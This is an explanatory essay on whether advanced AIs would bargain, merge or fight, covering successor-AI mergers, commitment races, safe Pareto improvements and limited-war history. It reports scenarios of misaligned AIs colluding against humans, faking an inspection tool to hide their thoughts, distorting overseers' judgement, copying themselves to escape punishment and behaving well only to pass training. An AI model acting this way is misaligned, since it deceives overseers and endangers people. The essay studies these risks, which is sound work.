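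An early statement of the idea, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), compares two AIs with two companies that want to work together. Companies can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which gives them managers and employees whose interests differ from those of the firm. AIs might merge without that conflict of interest by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they owned. Dai thought it much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing one was running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one.

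A merger would also save the resources spent on staying armed, since a successor with no rival would not need an army. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to peace if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. An AI that expected to exist for millions of years might find that even a small permanent army would use a great deal of resources over that time.

The weighted average can leave one AI with nothing, even if its goals have the larger weight. Suppose A's goals get a weight of 0.7 and B's get 0.3, but B's goals are three times as easy to satisfy. Each unit of resources then adds 0.7 to the total if spent on A's goals and 0.9 if spent on B's, so the successor would spend everything on B's. Careful AIs would notice this and might ask for guaranteed shares. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario by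 the AI Futures Project, describes such a successor, which enforces limits of 25 percent of the resources in space for one AI and 50 percent for another.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, gives the most detailed account of how a handover might work. In it, an American and a Chinese AI, both secretly misaligned, help their countries build huge new arsenals. They then propose peace, which a successor they design together, Consensus-1, is meant to secure. Under international monitoring, the two countries replace the chips running the old AIs with chips running Consensus-1. The deal is really between the two AIs, and it goes against people's interests.

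The new AI replaces the old ones in stages, which is meant to make cheating unattractive. Suppose each country has infrastructure with a strength of 100, and the new AI controls 30 percent of it on both sides. An old AI that breaks the deal at this point has 70 left and faces 130, which is the 30 it has handed over plus its rival's 100. In general, if a share f has changed hands, a cheat has 100(1 − f) against 100(1 + f), so halfway through the handover it is outmatched by three to one.

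Going first is dangerous in ordinary disarmament, but much less so in this handover. If A has replaced 30 percent of its infrastructure and B has replaced none, B still faces all of A's infrastructure if it attacks, because the replaced part runs the new AI and will defend the agreement. Secret data centres pose a greater threat. *AI 2027* relies on the new AI to find them, and the AI has more means to do so as it controls more of each country.

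This arithmetic holds only if the stronger side wins, and a surprise attack with 70 might still defeat 130. The deterrent is weakest in the first few days, when a cheat has perhaps 95 against 105, but cheating is then hardly more tempting than it was before the deal. A more serious danger is that one side could tamper with the successor's design so that it secretly serves that side alone. That side would then win everything without fighting, and the staged handover would help it do so. The scheme therefore depends on both AIs being able to tell what the successor wants.

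*AI 2027* concedes that nobody can build such a successor today but expects it to be easy once someone has worked out how to give a superintelligence the goals its designers intend. An AI that can reliably follow its developers' instructions could just as reliably follow a treaty. Gatlen is more doubtful in *AI 2027 Response*. He expects advanced AIs to worry that their own successors might not share their goals, and he finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation is so difficult.

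Inequality alone is a weak objection, because in Fearon's model it changes the terms of a deal but still leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. It would matter if the stronger AI could win with almost no losses, or if its lead were growing so fast that the weaker one had to fight immediately. The worry about successors is more serious, because an AI that didn't know how to pass on its own goals could hardly trust a successor design that had to combine them with a rival's.

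### Can one AI read another now?

Present systems are far from being able to inspect each other in this way. Language models are neural networks whose behaviour is determined by billions of numbers set in training, none of which is labelled as a goal or a promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system had the transparency their scheme requires. They also doubted that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

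Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, has made progress since then. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded within days, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A rival AI would probably need similar access, but states and companies keep their models' internals and training data secret.

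Another Anthropic project that year traced the steps a model took to reach particular answers. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. A peace treaty would require proof that a rival has no hidden objective. Finding a planted objective in a cooperative test is encouraging, but it falls far short of that proof.

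People did most of the inspecting in those projects, and advanced AIs might be far better at it. They could also make themselves easier to inspect. In *AI 2027*, the American AI learns to understand its own network and rewrites much of it as long but readable code. An AI that wanted a rival's trust would have a strong reason to do the same.

The AI would have an equally strong reason to fake it. In the same scenario, it builds a false inspection tool that gives accurate results in every test case but always reports that the AI's own thoughts are harmless. A rival of similar ability would be harder to fool than the people it deceives, who are much less capable. But the rival would have to build its own tools instead of trusting the ones it was given, and a fast-moving crisis might not leave enough time.

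### Would coordination be cheap?

People have long disagreed about whether AIs will overcome these problems. In 2019, Dai argued that AIs would find coordination easy. He thought the main obstacle to human cooperation was enforcement. Large companies, for example, waste effort on office politics and on watching for slackers. Everyone would be better off if this stopped, but no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Dai argued that AIs would not have this problem if they could merge their goals or jointly build a successor.

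Critics replied that dividing the gains is a separate obstacle from enforcing the deal. Children fight over a toy and couples argue about the dishes even when neither side expects the other to break an agreement. Dai guessed that AIs would be better at bargaining too, perhaps because they could inspect their own goals and feed them into a formula for a fair split, but he admitted that he had not thought much about it. His case is weaker on bargaining than on enforcement, because two AIs could each commit to a different idea of a fair split before they met.

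Other critics questioned whether AIs will have goals that anyone could merge. A neural network's goals may be spread throughout the network and mixed up with its knowledge, and reading them might be as hopeless as reading a person's intentions from a brain scan. Dai answered that AIs would only need to isolate the part of the network that holds the goals, not translate it into a formula. He expected any AIs that couldn't do this to lose out to others that were almost as intelligent and could.

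He made the same point more generally. Developers, or competition among AIs, can produce a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than people are, and they will tend to win because coordination brings large advantages. The argument doesn't depend on any particular technique, so the failure of one would not refute it.

But selection doesn't reward every kind of cooperation. In nature, an animal that benefits from others' restraint but shows none itself often does better than they do, which is one reason aggression persists. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that both sides take part. Such a mechanism would shut out free-riders, but AIs would first have to build it. Selection also needs time and many competitors, and a handful of AIs in their first serious crisis might have neither.

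AIs might find some kinds of cooperation harder than people do. An AI that broke an agreement could escape punishment by copying itself to machines around the world, whereas a person has only one body to hide from the police. AIs might also differ from each other far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Hiding is less of a problem when an AI stands to gain a lot by breaking an agreement, because using those gains takes power stations and data centres that a rival can see. But a small hidden copy could do great damage with a pathogen, and a treaty that relied mainly on monitoring large data centres would probably miss it.

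The most important objection for people is about timing. Present AIs can't merge, and the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. AIs may gain control of armies when they are only slightly better than people at making agreements. The timing is favorable in *AI 2027*, where the American AI learns to read its own network in late 2027, before either country has built its new weapons. But nuclear arsenals already exist, so an AI that a government put in charge of one could fight a ruinous war long before it could tell whether a rival intended to keep an agreement.

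## When would agreements between AIs fail?

In 2022, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk set out the conditions under which highly capable AIs would still go to war. Either no settlement is better for all of them than fighting, or they become able to fight before they become able to avoid fighting. The researchers added that inspection and binding promises, the tools that let AIs trust each other, can't prevent every war. Two AIs might bind themselves to conflicting demands, or an AI might want to fight.

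### Weapons may come before inspection

AIs may gain control of weapons before they can inspect each other, and each has a reason not to make itself readable to the other. An AI might have to rewrite much of its own network to become readable, which would take time and computing power away from growth. In the earlier example of two growing economies, an AI that stopped growing for one doubling time ended up with a third of the total. Both AIs might be willing to make themselves readable at the same pace, but until they can inspect each other, neither can easily tell whether the other has started.

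Some private information may also be too complex to verify. A rival can count an AI's drones, but predicting how the AI would act in a crisis that has never happened is much harder, even with full access to its code. Someone can read every line of a chess program and still need to watch it play to learn how strong it is. Better tools help, but the AIs that build them are probably also harder to understand. An AI could hand its treaty obligations to a small program that is easy to check, but its rival would still need to know that this program controlled the weapons.

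Agreements could fail even if each AI is faithful to its own side. Developers might build a military AI on a design that can't disclose its plans or make binding commitments, and discover the problem only in a crisis. An AI might gradually distort the judgement of the people overseeing it. Or an opening attack might kill the overseers who would have stopped the AI from acting on a misunderstanding of what they wanted. In each case, the AI could fight a war that its own side would not have approved on reflection.

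### Demands that cannot both be met

Suppose AIs have solved these problems and can enforce every promise. Two of them, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Before they meet, each must either bind itself to insist on 70 or stay flexible. If both insist, they fight and destroy everything. The table lists A's result first.

| | B insists | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
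| A stays flexible | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B insists. A can expect 70(1 − q) from insisting and 30q + 50(1 − q) from staying flexible, so insisting pays whenever

q < 0.4

If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B will insist, insisting is worth 56 to A and staying flexible is worth 46. B may reason the same way, and then both insist and get nothing. Enforcement doesn't help here, because if the AIs could break their promises, either could back down at the last moment and take 30.

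DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how agreement could fail between AIs that can verify each other's commitments. Each builds a successor that must demand 60 percent of some resource, and because verification takes time, both demands are locked in before either AI can check the other's. Each AI could include an escape clause that drops its demand if its rival has made an incompatible one, but it may decide not to, because a rival that expected the clause to work would demand more.

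Agreements can also fail when the AIs can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for employers who prefer different times. One possible program asks for its own employer's time but gives way to any program that always insists. If each assistant expects to face this program, its best choice is to always insist. Both then insist, and the meeting never happens.

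### The race to commit first

If B learned that A had already bound itself to insist, B would do best to accept 30. Each AI therefore wants to commit before its rival. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do so at once, they crash.

In such a race, what an AI knows about its rival when it commits matters more than the clock time. An AI can't be swayed by a commitment it doesn't know about, so it may prefer to commit before it investigates its rival. It would make better decisions if it thought longer and learned more, but it would also risk discovering a demand that it then had to accept.

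In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash solution, a formula for a fair split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet and are locked into total war.

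The two formulas can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 power stations, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, together they demand 117 power stations, and each sees its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying.

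Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would avoid this trap by making excessive demands unprofitable. In the game above, an AI that considered 50 fair could accept a demand for 70 with a probability just under 5/7. The rival would then get slightly less than 50 on average, so it would gain nothing by insisting. The AI could refuse smaller demands less often, so minor disagreements about fairness would rarely lead to war.

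But this policy works only if the rival takes it into account before committing. A rival that has already committed to demanding 70 will still demand it, and about 29 percent of these encounters will end in a fight. The rival might have committed because it expected most others to give in, or because it feared exploitation and adopted its own rule against compromise. Dai, who is otherwise optimistic about coordination between AIs, is less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress.

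Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk warned that modest improvements in the ability to make commitments could make conflict worse. AIs that can't bind themselves at all can back down when they see a clash coming, and AIs that can make detailed promises about how they will respond to each other's promises also have ways to avoid one. The risk of conflict is higher between these extremes, when an AI can lock in its own demand but can't quickly check its rival's or adjust to it. Greater transparency can also make conflict worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it may make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

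### Making a clash less destructive

One way to deal with incompatible demands is to accept that they may happen and replace the war that would follow with something milder. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that they all do at least as well as before, whatever strategies they would have used. The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which gives the example of two countries that both want to annex a desert with large oil reserves and both fear a war if neither gives way. The countries might tell their negotiators to bargain as hard as ever but to settle any deadlock with a lottery with the same odds as the war.

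AIs could similarly agree to simulate the war and honour the result. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the say, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both keep their demands but agree that if the talks fail, each may try to take over without using a doomsday device. They would still fight, but both AIs and any people living nearby would prefer that fight to the doomsday device.

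Another version uses a surrogate goal, a new and otherwise unimportant goal that an AI gives its successor to draw threats away from what it cares about. Suppose A cares about its cities. It could build a successor that minds losing a worthless monument slightly more than losing a city. B would then do better to threaten the monument, and if talks failed, B would destroy the monument instead of a city. The successor must give in to threats against the monument about as readily as A would have given in to threats against the cities, or B would have no reason to threaten the monument instead. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) have begun applying the idea to agents built on language models.

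All these schemes are attractive because the AIs don't have to agree on what is fair. They can keep their incompatible demands and still avoid the worst consequences.

### Why a milder clash can backfire

A milder clash also makes insisting less risky. Suppose that in the game above, two insisting AIs get 20 each instead of nothing. Insisting is then worth 20q + 70(1 − q), and it is the better choice whenever q is below two thirds. An AI that sees a 50 percent chance of a clash would have stayed flexible before, but will now insist.

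The next table shows how much this matters if the AIs are alike and each correctly estimates how often the other insists. They then settle at the rate of insisting that makes insisting and staying flexible equally good for each AI on average.

| What each side gets from a clash | Insisting pays if q is below | How often both insist | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
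| 20 | 67% | 44% | 36.7 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |

The AIs do worse as clashes become milder, because they clash so much more often. If they committed to insisting no more than 40 percent of the time, as before, raising the value of a clash from 0 to 20 would increase their average result from 42 to 45.2. The method therefore helps them only if they also commit not to insist more often because of it.

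People's interest in the outcome differs from the AIs'. If the AIs only simulate their wars, people are safe however often the AIs clash. If the milder clash is still a real war, war would happen 44 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, so people would benefit only if the milder war did less than about 36 percent as much damage as the harsher one.

It would be better to make the clash less harmful without changing the incentive to insist. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for ways to do this by replacing a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better results. The method allows each player's payoffs to be stretched or shifted, but only by the same rule for every outcome. This can't work in our game if the two AIs only make payments to each other. Whenever at least one of them is flexible, they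 share all 100 units, so neither can get more than its 30, 50 or 70 without the other getting less. The rule therefore has to leave those three payoffs unchanged, which means it also leaves the clash payoff at zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose getting around this by bringing in an outsider. The AIs sell a contract in advance and promise that if they both insist, they will give all 100 units to its holder instead of fighting. A buyer who expects both to insist 16 percent of the time should pay up to 16 for the contract, which gives each AI 8. This adds 8 to each AI's payoff in every outcome, so insisting is still the better choice only when q is below 40 percent, and each AI's average rises from 42 to 50. But the buyer would need to have something both AIs wanted and no influence over how either played, and it's unclear who that would be in a world dominated by two powerful AIs.

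### Would each AI agree to it?

Every AI does at least as well if all of them adopt a given safe Pareto improvement, but each may still worry that its willingness to take part will encourage the others to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this worry need not stop them from taking part. Their programs first work out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful, each program lists the alternatives it would accept, and they choose one that appears on both lists. Each side is then guaranteed at least the payoff from its least favourite non-wasteful outcome, which is 30 in the insisting game.

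In the last table, guaranteeing 30 makes both sides insist every time. The proof avoids this result by assuming that neither side expects to be punished for its willingness to renegotiate, for instance by facing higher demands. It also assumes that the AIs choose their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the published programs offer the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but the details still need checking.

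It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI not to raise its demands. An AI might seem fair because it demands 60 percent whether or not its rival joins the scheme, yet have chosen 60 only because it expected the rival to join. Otherwise, it would have demanded 50. Researchers haven't settled whether the rival should object to that.

The AIs must also choose the same improvement, and different improvements may favour different sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments created many more opportunities for improvement but tended to make choosing between them harder. Some practical requirements may be easier to relax, such as the need for the AIs to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely instead on promises whose breach others can observe afterwards, such as a promise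 to disarm. These would suit a dispute in which the AIs can survive being cheated, but not one that a single surprise attack could end.

People could also rule out these schemes by accident. Developers might reasonably forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even one that would stop further destruction.

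### AIs that want to fight

An AI might value a rival's losses for their own sake, and not only fight to gain resources. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing the world's chip factories, A would lose 10 units by fighting and B would lose 15, so they could settle on anything that gave A between 60 and 85. If each also counts every unit its rival loses as half a unit gained, A will refuse anything below about 68 and B will refuse to give A more than about 77, so the range shrinks from 25 units to about 8. If A also thinks its chance of winning is 80 percent while B thinks A's chance is 70 percent, no deal is possible. The same disagreement did not prevent a deal when neither AI was spiteful.

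A love of risk can also make war attractive, but this matters less if the AIs can make binding promises, because they can then agree to a lottery instead. A refusal to forgive is harder to solve. Suppose two AIs would each respond to any apparent betrayal with permanent war. If there is a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of war within 50 years is about 40 percent. People seldom keep such vows, but as Kokotajlo points out, an AI could make one simply by altering its code.

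Competitive training might produce AIs that are spiteful, risk-seeking or unforgiving. If developers train two AIs against each other and keep the winner, reducing the opponent's score by ten points is as useful as gaining ten, so the training could reward spite even if nobody intended it. In a contest between a thousand AIs, hurting one opponent would barely improve an AI's rank, so training would reward spite much less. But large contests could favour AIs that take risks, because a strategy with highly variable results is more likely to come first than a steady one with the same average. Repeated contests might favour AIs that never forgive, if their reputation deterred others from cheating them.

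Nobody knows whether advanced AIs would acquire spiteful preferences or keep them outside training. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think developers could reduce the danger by avoiding training environments that reward spite. They suggest this might help even with a misaligned AI, provided developers did it before the AI learned to behave well just to get through training.

### The most dangerous period

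The danger looks greatest once AIs control powerful weapons and can lock in their own demands, but before they can quickly inspect each other and adjust their commitments in response. This period could last years, or only weeks if AI research speeds up sharply, and it might never happen if inspection develops first. But its effects could outlast it, because an AI might bind its successors to a demand long before they meet a rival that refuses it.

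The theory proves that rational AIs can fight even when every promise is enforceable, so intelligence and binding contracts don't guarantee peace. It doesn't show how often they would fight. The 40 percent threshold, for example, comes from the numbers chosen for the game. If an insister demanded 60 instead of 70 and left its rival 40, insisting would be the better choice only when the chance of a clash was below 20 percent. The result also depends heavily on what AIs believe about each other, which the theory can't predict.

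The researchers who take these failures most seriously generally don't expect them to be the norm. Kokotajlo described his original claims as weakly held, though he later called the problem one of the most important to think about. He has since said that if AIs took over and handled such disputes only as well as people do, they would most likely talk things over, fight occasionally and eventually build a stable society. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't confident enough to leave it to them. An occasional fight could still be catastrophic for people if the AIs had nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

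## If AIs fought anyway, would they limit their weapons?

Two AIs that can't agree on how to divide the world's resources might still agree to limit a war over them. In a limited war, each side holds back weapons it could use or spares targets it could hit, usually because it expects the other side to do the same. The right limits could keep the Earth habitable even after bargaining had failed.

In the Korean War, American forces did not use nuclear weapons or bomb China. Their opponents did not bomb American bases in Japan or the port of Pusan, which the American army needed for supplies. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this war in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. He argued that enemies in a limited war bargain over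 both who gets what and how they will fight.

### Why a limit needs an obvious line

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a simple game to show why limits on weapons are fragile. He applies it to a war between AIs and people, but it works equally well for two AIs, A and B. The payoffs below are his multiplied by 100, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
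| A holds back | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| A fights without limits | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 40r to A, and fighting without limits is worth 30r + 10(1 − r), so A holds back only if r is above one half. Neither AI gains by breaking a limit that the other keeps, so they don't need anyone to enforce it, but each has to believe that the other will probably hold back. If breaking a limit that B kept were worth 50 instead of 30, A would break it whatever it expected B to do, and only fear of B's later revenge could stop it.

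Confidence can come from a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to pick it. People who will win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to name 1. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that limits in war work in much the same way, so a limit has to mark a difference in kind and not just in degree. "No gas" is a clear rule, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A river or a coastline makes a good border because an attack across water is unmistakable, while a small advance across open country is ambiguous.

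Generals depend on simple limits because they bargain mostly through their actions, which can't convey detailed terms. AIs could exchange a thousand-page agreement in seconds, perhaps allowing ten nuclear weapons, all to be used far out at sea. But each would have to check that the other was complying, possibly after the fighting had cut their communications. Two AIs that had already deadlocked over what is fair might also deadlock over the detailed terms, and an obvious limit would give them less to argue about.

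Even a good limit on weapons can fail under pressure. Schelling compared limited war to fighting in a canoe, where any blow hard enough to hurt might also tip the canoe over (Conversable Economist, *Fighting in a Canoe*, 2022). He thought a side might accept a limited defeat rather than break the rules, because the enemies might not find new ones in time. An AI that expected its rival to delete it would have no such reason to accept defeat.

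Schelling recommended preparing in peacetime to limit a war, for instance by deciding who would send and receive messages if the usual channels were destroyed. One side can also help by announcing limits on its own, because its rival then knows what they are. But a side may refuse to discuss limits in order to keep the prospect of war frightening enough to deter its rival.

### Which weapons would hurt the AIs themselves?

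Self-interest gives AIs a reason to avoid some weapons more than others.

| Means of war | Does it harm the AIs' hardware and supplies? | Does it harm people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes. They destroy data centres and power lines, and smoke weakens solar power. | Yes, through blast, fire, radiation and famine. |
| Pathogens | No, unless the AIs need human workers. | Yes, and possibly everywhere. |
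| Ruin of farmland and water | Only partly. Chip plants need clean water, and human workers need food. | Yes, through hunger, thirst and disease. |
| Attacks on power and chip plants | Yes, directly. | Yes, when pumps, hospitals and food supplies fail. |

A weapon that can hurt an AI is also useful against a rival AI, so this vulnerability leads to restraint only if both AIs share it and each can retaliate. Nuclear weapons and attacks on power plants and chip plants fit this best, because each AI would have a lot to lose and a chip plant takes years to rebuild.

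Two warring AIs would both have a selfish reason to avoid using pathogens only if both depended on human workers. If AI B needs people to run its power stations and AI A has robots, A could release a disease that cripples B and leaves A's own machines running. B could not do the same damage to A with a disease. The disease might also spread far beyond B's workers, and A would have no selfish reason to mind. The same is largely true of destroying farmland, since an AI needs crops only to feed its human workers.

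### Why armies did not gas each other

In the best-known case of restraint, armies rarely used poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, even though each of the main powers in Europe had plenty of it. During the war, Germany made about 70,000 tons of chemical agents, Britain about 40,000, and the United States 135,000.

Fear of retaliation was one reason the Allies didn't use poison gas in World War II. In 1943, an American general wanted to use gas against Japan, but the Army's planners objected that Germany might then use it against the coming landings in France. According to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), Winston Churchill considered gassing German cities in 1944, after flying bombs hit Britain. His military advisers told him that gas would not be decisive, would take aircraft away from ordinary bombing, and would probably lead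 Germany to retaliate.

Gas was also a nuisance to use. *Why Not Poison?* (Meselson, 1969) reviews a history by Frederic Brown, an American officer, who concluded that armies had so little interest in gas that the question of using it first rarely reached political leaders. Soldiers had to eat, sleep and fight in protective clothing, and gas added to the load on supply lines without replacing anything else. Morality mattered as well. President Roosevelt publicly promised that America would not use gas first, and for much of the war about three quarters of Americans opposed using it first.

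These reasons weakened when the enemy could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* describes a 1939 order from Japan's high command telling units in China to use a gas that was either mustard or lewisite, both of which can kill. In 1941 gas helped Japanese troops avert defeat at Ichang. Japan did not use gas against the Western powers, which could have responded with far more of it. After Germany surrendered, George Marshall, the head of the American army, argued for gassing the last Japanese defenders. By then America had made about 18 times as much gas as Japan.

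The restraint also did little to protect people outside the fighting forces. *Pressing at the Limits* notes that the Allies' threats to retaliate for gas protected only members of the coalition against the Axis. Germany did not use gas on Allied troops, but it murdered Jews in gas chambers. When a small group in the United States asked Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped, the military chiefs replied that this was not their business. Other weapons also still killed civilians. The two atomic bombs alone killed between 110,000 and 250,000 people.

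If AIs behaved in the same way, they would avoid weapons that offered little military advantage and that a rival could also use against them. This restraint would protect people only if hurting them also hurt an AI that could retaliate.

### Why the nuclear powers moved their tests underground

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is closer to an agreement to spare the Earth. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, largely because fallout was spreading around the world. In 1954 an American test at Bikini, in the Pacific, was almost twice as powerful as predicted and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Researchers later found more radioactive strontium in children born after large-scale testing began (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017).

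The talks took eight years, mostly because the two sides disagreed about how to detect cheating. It was hard to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without sending inspectors. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 they dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished the treaty within ten days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains that both sides already trusted their own instruments to detect tests in the places the treaty covered.

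The treaty cut fallout sharply, but France and China never signed it and kept testing. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. An earlier informal pause had lasted less than three years before the Soviet Union broke it.

AIs could make similar agreements where each can watch the other without inspectors. They could easily detect a nuclear explosion in the open air, but they might never notice a small laboratory growing a virus. Their motives might also differ from those of American and Soviet leaders, whose children drank contaminated milk. Fallout at those levels would barely affect a data centre. AIs would have more reason to agree to limit pollution that harms machines, such as orbital debris, which can destroy satellites.

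### Why rules about farmland and weather are weaker

In 1977 states agreed on two sets of rules that deal more directly with war that ruins the Earth. The first, a treaty known as ENMOD, followed American attempts to change the weather in Vietnam. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes how American aircraft seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon. ENMOD bans the hostile use of techniques that deliberately alter the environment if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". FAS lists changes to the climate, ocean currents and the ozone layer among the effects that might count.

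ENMOD's threshold is the kind of limit that Schelling considered weak. States agreed that "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, but an army that ruins a hundred square kilometres can claim to have kept the rule. The treaty also applies only to deliberate manipulation of natural processes, so smoke from burning cities and waste heat from a race to build factories would probably fall outside it.

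The other set of rules, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets an even higher threshold. According to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, it forbids damage to nature only if it is widespread, long-term and severe all at once. The protocol also bans the destruction of things that civilians need to survive, such as crops and drinking water. But *Practice Relating to Rule 54*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes an exception. A state defending its own territory against invasion may destroy these things on land it still controls if military necessity requires it. A side is most tempted to use scorched-earth tactics when it is about to lose ground, so the exception applies in one of the most dangerous situations.

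Iraq was a party to neither treaty when its troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991. It's hard to say how often the rules have restrained anyone else. Few armies have had a useful way to change the weather, and some have spared crops only because they had better targets. In 1945 the American air force rejected a plan to spray Japan's rice fields with mustard gas because bombing would work faster and more reliably.

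### Do AIs have anything like cities?

Goldstein thinks a war between AIs and people would lack most of the distinctions that have limited human wars. States spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. If any AI can switch from office work to fighting, there may be no civilian AIs for people to spare in return. The differences between kinds of weapon might also matter little to AIs. A disease can't harm software, and an AI with copies in many places may not see much difference between a nuclear weapon and a conventional one.

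Distance helps keep human enemies apart because armies grow weaker far from home, but an AI can attack through a network from anywhere. Its data centres may also be in human cities, so people could not bomb them without killing the people living nearby. Goldstein suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each city with a group of data centres, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, and keeping civilian and military AIs clearly separate.

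Readers of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a forum post that introduces the paper, questioned whether AIs would form a single side. Goldstein replies that separate AIs could still act together, and that a group of them would be enough for a war. Another reader thought that bargaining with a hostile AI might be like bargaining with a hurricane. This objection does limit Goldstein's argument, which applies only to AIs that plan around what others will do and are not strong enough to ignore them.

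Goldstein may also exaggerate how little AIs have to lose. Large data centres and chip plants are expensive, easy to find and impossible to move quickly. But an AI with backups elsewhere could recover from losing a data centre, whereas people killed in an attack on a city cannot be brought back. A list of what each target is worth would have to account for this difference, and the AI might lie about which sites it valued.

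### What two AIs would treat as off limits

Two AIs fighting each other would have much more in common. Both would probably need chips, electricity and some way to negotiate, so each could threaten to retaliate in kind against any attack. "No attacks on chip plants" is a simple rule, and satellites could show when one side had broken it. The AIs might also agree not to cut the link they use for negotiating, or to delete captured copies of each other, much as armies keep prisoners alive to exchange them.

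None of these rules is designed to protect people, although one might benefit a city near a chip plant. Two AIs that rely on robots could follow every rule while spreading disease or ruining harvests. People's safety may depend most on whether AIs also adopt limits that matter little to the AIs themselves.

AIs at war might limit their weapons, because rivals can settle on a focal point, a limit that stands out to both sides, even if it isn't useful in itself. Schelling points out that an army can stop at a line of latitude simply because the line is on everyone's map. AIs that learned from human writing would know that people treat nuclear and biological weapons as different from the rest, and each would know that its rival knew this. If they needed a limit quickly, they might use this existing one. The protection would be fragile, because an AI would abandon the limit once it saw a large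 advantage in crossing it.

### Could AIs settle a war without much destruction?

Kokotajlo has suggested that wars between AIs might be gentler than ours. When hunter-gatherers fought, he wrote, the winners often killed all the men, whereas farming societies sometimes let the losers live and pay tribute. Modern states have adopted rules against massacre and slavery. If the trend continued, AIs might fight mainly through manoeuvre, propaganda and hacking. An AI that was clearly losing would surrender quickly and survive with less influence, and perhaps no property would be destroyed.

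He called this guesswork and partly hearsay. He was more confident of a different trend, in which groups that coordinate well shut weaker groups out of their deals. His caution seems right, because weapons became far more destructive as the rules of war developed. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people despite decades of treaties on how to fight.

Limiting the fight to hacking fits the bargaining model, since hacking could settle a disagreement about who would win before the AIs destroyed much. But the loser would surrender only if it believed the winner would let it keep something. Hacking that shut down power grids would still kill people.

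### How long would AIs need people?

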